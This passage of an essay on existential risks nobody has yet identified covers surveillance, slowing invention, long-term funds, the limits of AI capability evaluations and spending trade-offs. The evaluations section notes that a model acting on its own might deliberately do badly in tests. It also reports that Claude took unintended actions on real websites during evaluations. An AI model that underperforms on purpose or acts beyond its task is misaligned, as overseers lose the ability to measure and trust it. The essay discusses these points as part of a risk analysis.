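The surveillance could also cause an existential catastrophe by making a dictatorship permanent. If the system reduced the risk from dangerous inventions by 2 percentage points but raised the risk from permanent tyranny by 3, humanity would be worse off. Nobody has reliable figures for either effect. Bostrom recognises the danger and warns that building the system even only for emergencies would be risky, because someone could misuse it later.

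He argues that a sufficiently dangerous discovery might make total surveillance necessary, but doesn't recommend introducing it now. The case for it is weak while the danger remains unidentified. No government has ever prevented such a threat this way, and the worst side effect of total surveillance might be impossible to reverse.

### Slowing down or changing the order

If dangerous inventions are the main source of unidentified risk, people could reduce it by inventing things more slowly and using the extra time to find problems. Suppose it takes five years to discover and fix a hidden flaw. At 100 inventions a year, society is always using 500 technologies that it hasn't had time to check, but at 50 a year, only 250. Slowing down doesn't help much if each invention carries a fixed risk and civilisation eventually makes all of them anyway.

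Waiting also prolongs exposure to existing dangers. Natural extinction risks add little. Even at 1 in 14,000 a year, the most cautious upper limit inferred from humanity's survival so far, the chance of extinction over ten more years is only about 0.07 per cent. Ten more years with nuclear weapons and without new medicines could do much more harm. A country that slowed down alone might also leave the most dangerous work to less careful countries.

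In 2002 Bostrom proposed delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. This works best once someone has identified the danger, as the scientists who want to avoid creating mirror bacteria have done. Before that, people would have to guess which technologies are dangerous, and von Neumann doubted that anyone could separate the useful ones from the harmful. It is easier to recognise technologies that protect against many threats, such as equipment that detects unfamiliar diseases, and to develop those first.

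### Saving money for later

A fund could hold money until somebody identifies a danger, then pay for work on it. At 5 per cent annual growth after inflation, the money would grow to about 4.3 times its original value in 30 years. If there is also a 2 per cent chance each year that a government seizes the fund or its managers waste it, the expected value falls to about 2.4 times the original.

Benjamin Franklin's bequests provide some evidence that money set aside for the distant future can last. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, with instructions to lend the money to young tradesmen and let part of it grow for 200 years. By 1990 the funds held roughly $5 million in Boston and $2 million in Philadelphia, a difference that shows how much depends on management.

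Saving money in a fund suits dangers from future technology that give some warning, since the trustees don't have to choose a target in advance. It doesn't help against a danger that strikes without warning or arrives before the fund pays out. It also leaves less money to spend on known risks now.

### Tests that look for the wrong thing

AI companies already rely on a kind of hazard search when they run evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities. They often reason that a model that doesn't show a dangerous ability in testing probably can't do harm with it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, MIRI, November 2024) examines the limits of these tests.

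A successful test proves that a model has an ability, but a failed test may only mean that the testers used the wrong method. In one set of cybersecurity tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of the vulnerabilities of one type. When another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

In that case the testers at least knew which ability they were looking for. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers will miss some dangers completely because nobody will think to test for them. Models learn from different material than people do, and in different ways, so their abilities may not follow human patterns. A language model also trained on genetic data might identify a biological threat that no biologist had imagined.

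Testing the listed abilities more thoroughly can't remove the danger from unlisted ones. If a tenth of the danger comes from abilities nobody has listed, perfect tests for all the others still leave that tenth. Training a model to reveal an unlisted ability doesn't solve the problem either, because the trainers would need examples of an attack that nobody has discovered.

Barnett and Thiergart distinguish between people misusing a model and a model acting on its own. To prevent misuse, testers only have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, which is difficult but possible in principle. A model acting on its own might use an ability that no human had managed to bring out. It might also deliberately do badly in tests.

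Companies often look for milder abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, as an early warning. Nobody knows which milder abilities would precede an unidentified danger. Even when the danger is known, the milder and dangerous abilities might appear at the same time.

Open-ended testing can do better than a fixed checklist because it sometimes uncovers dangers that nobody had described. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, found the weaknesses in internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. But tests can also go wrong in ways their designers didn't expect. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed unintended actions, some of which Claude took on real websites during evaluations. Limiting what a model can access also helps, because it can contain some harmful behaviour that nobody predicted.

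### Known dangers or unidentified ones

Money spent on unidentified risks is not available for known ones. A simple way to compare the two uses is to multiply each risk by the share of it that a given budget would remove. Suppose a budget could remove 1 per cent of the risk from engineered pandemics, where scientists know what to work on, but only 0.1 per cent of the unidentified risk. Both percentages are invented, but the risk estimates below are published.

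| Source of the risk estimates | Points removed: engineered pandemics | Points removed: unidentified risks |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | 0.033 | 0.0033 |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

With Ord's estimates, the pandemic work is ten times as valuable as work on unidentified risks. With Pamlin and Armstrong's, the two are equal, because their estimate for unknown risks is ten times their estimate for engineered pandemics. Working on unidentified risks is the better choice only if those risks are much larger than a known risk or if the work is unusually effective. So far there is little evidence that either is true.

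Governments still have easy work left to do on known risks, which strengthens the case for focusing on them. Some of that work, such as hiring more staff, doesn't require a theory of unawareness. Ord pointed out in *The Precipice* that the body supporting the international ban on biological weapons had only four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant.

Some work on known dangers also protects against unidentified ones, so the choice is often less stark than the table suggests. If a network that can detect any unusual outbreak is about as good against known diseases as a vaccine against one virus, the network is the better buy, because it might also pick up a disease that nobody has imagined. Modest spending on broad searches and long-running measurements is also easy to justify, because such work has revealed unidentified dangers before. Large programmes aimed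 only at threats that nobody can describe are much harder to justify while basic work on known dangers remains undone.
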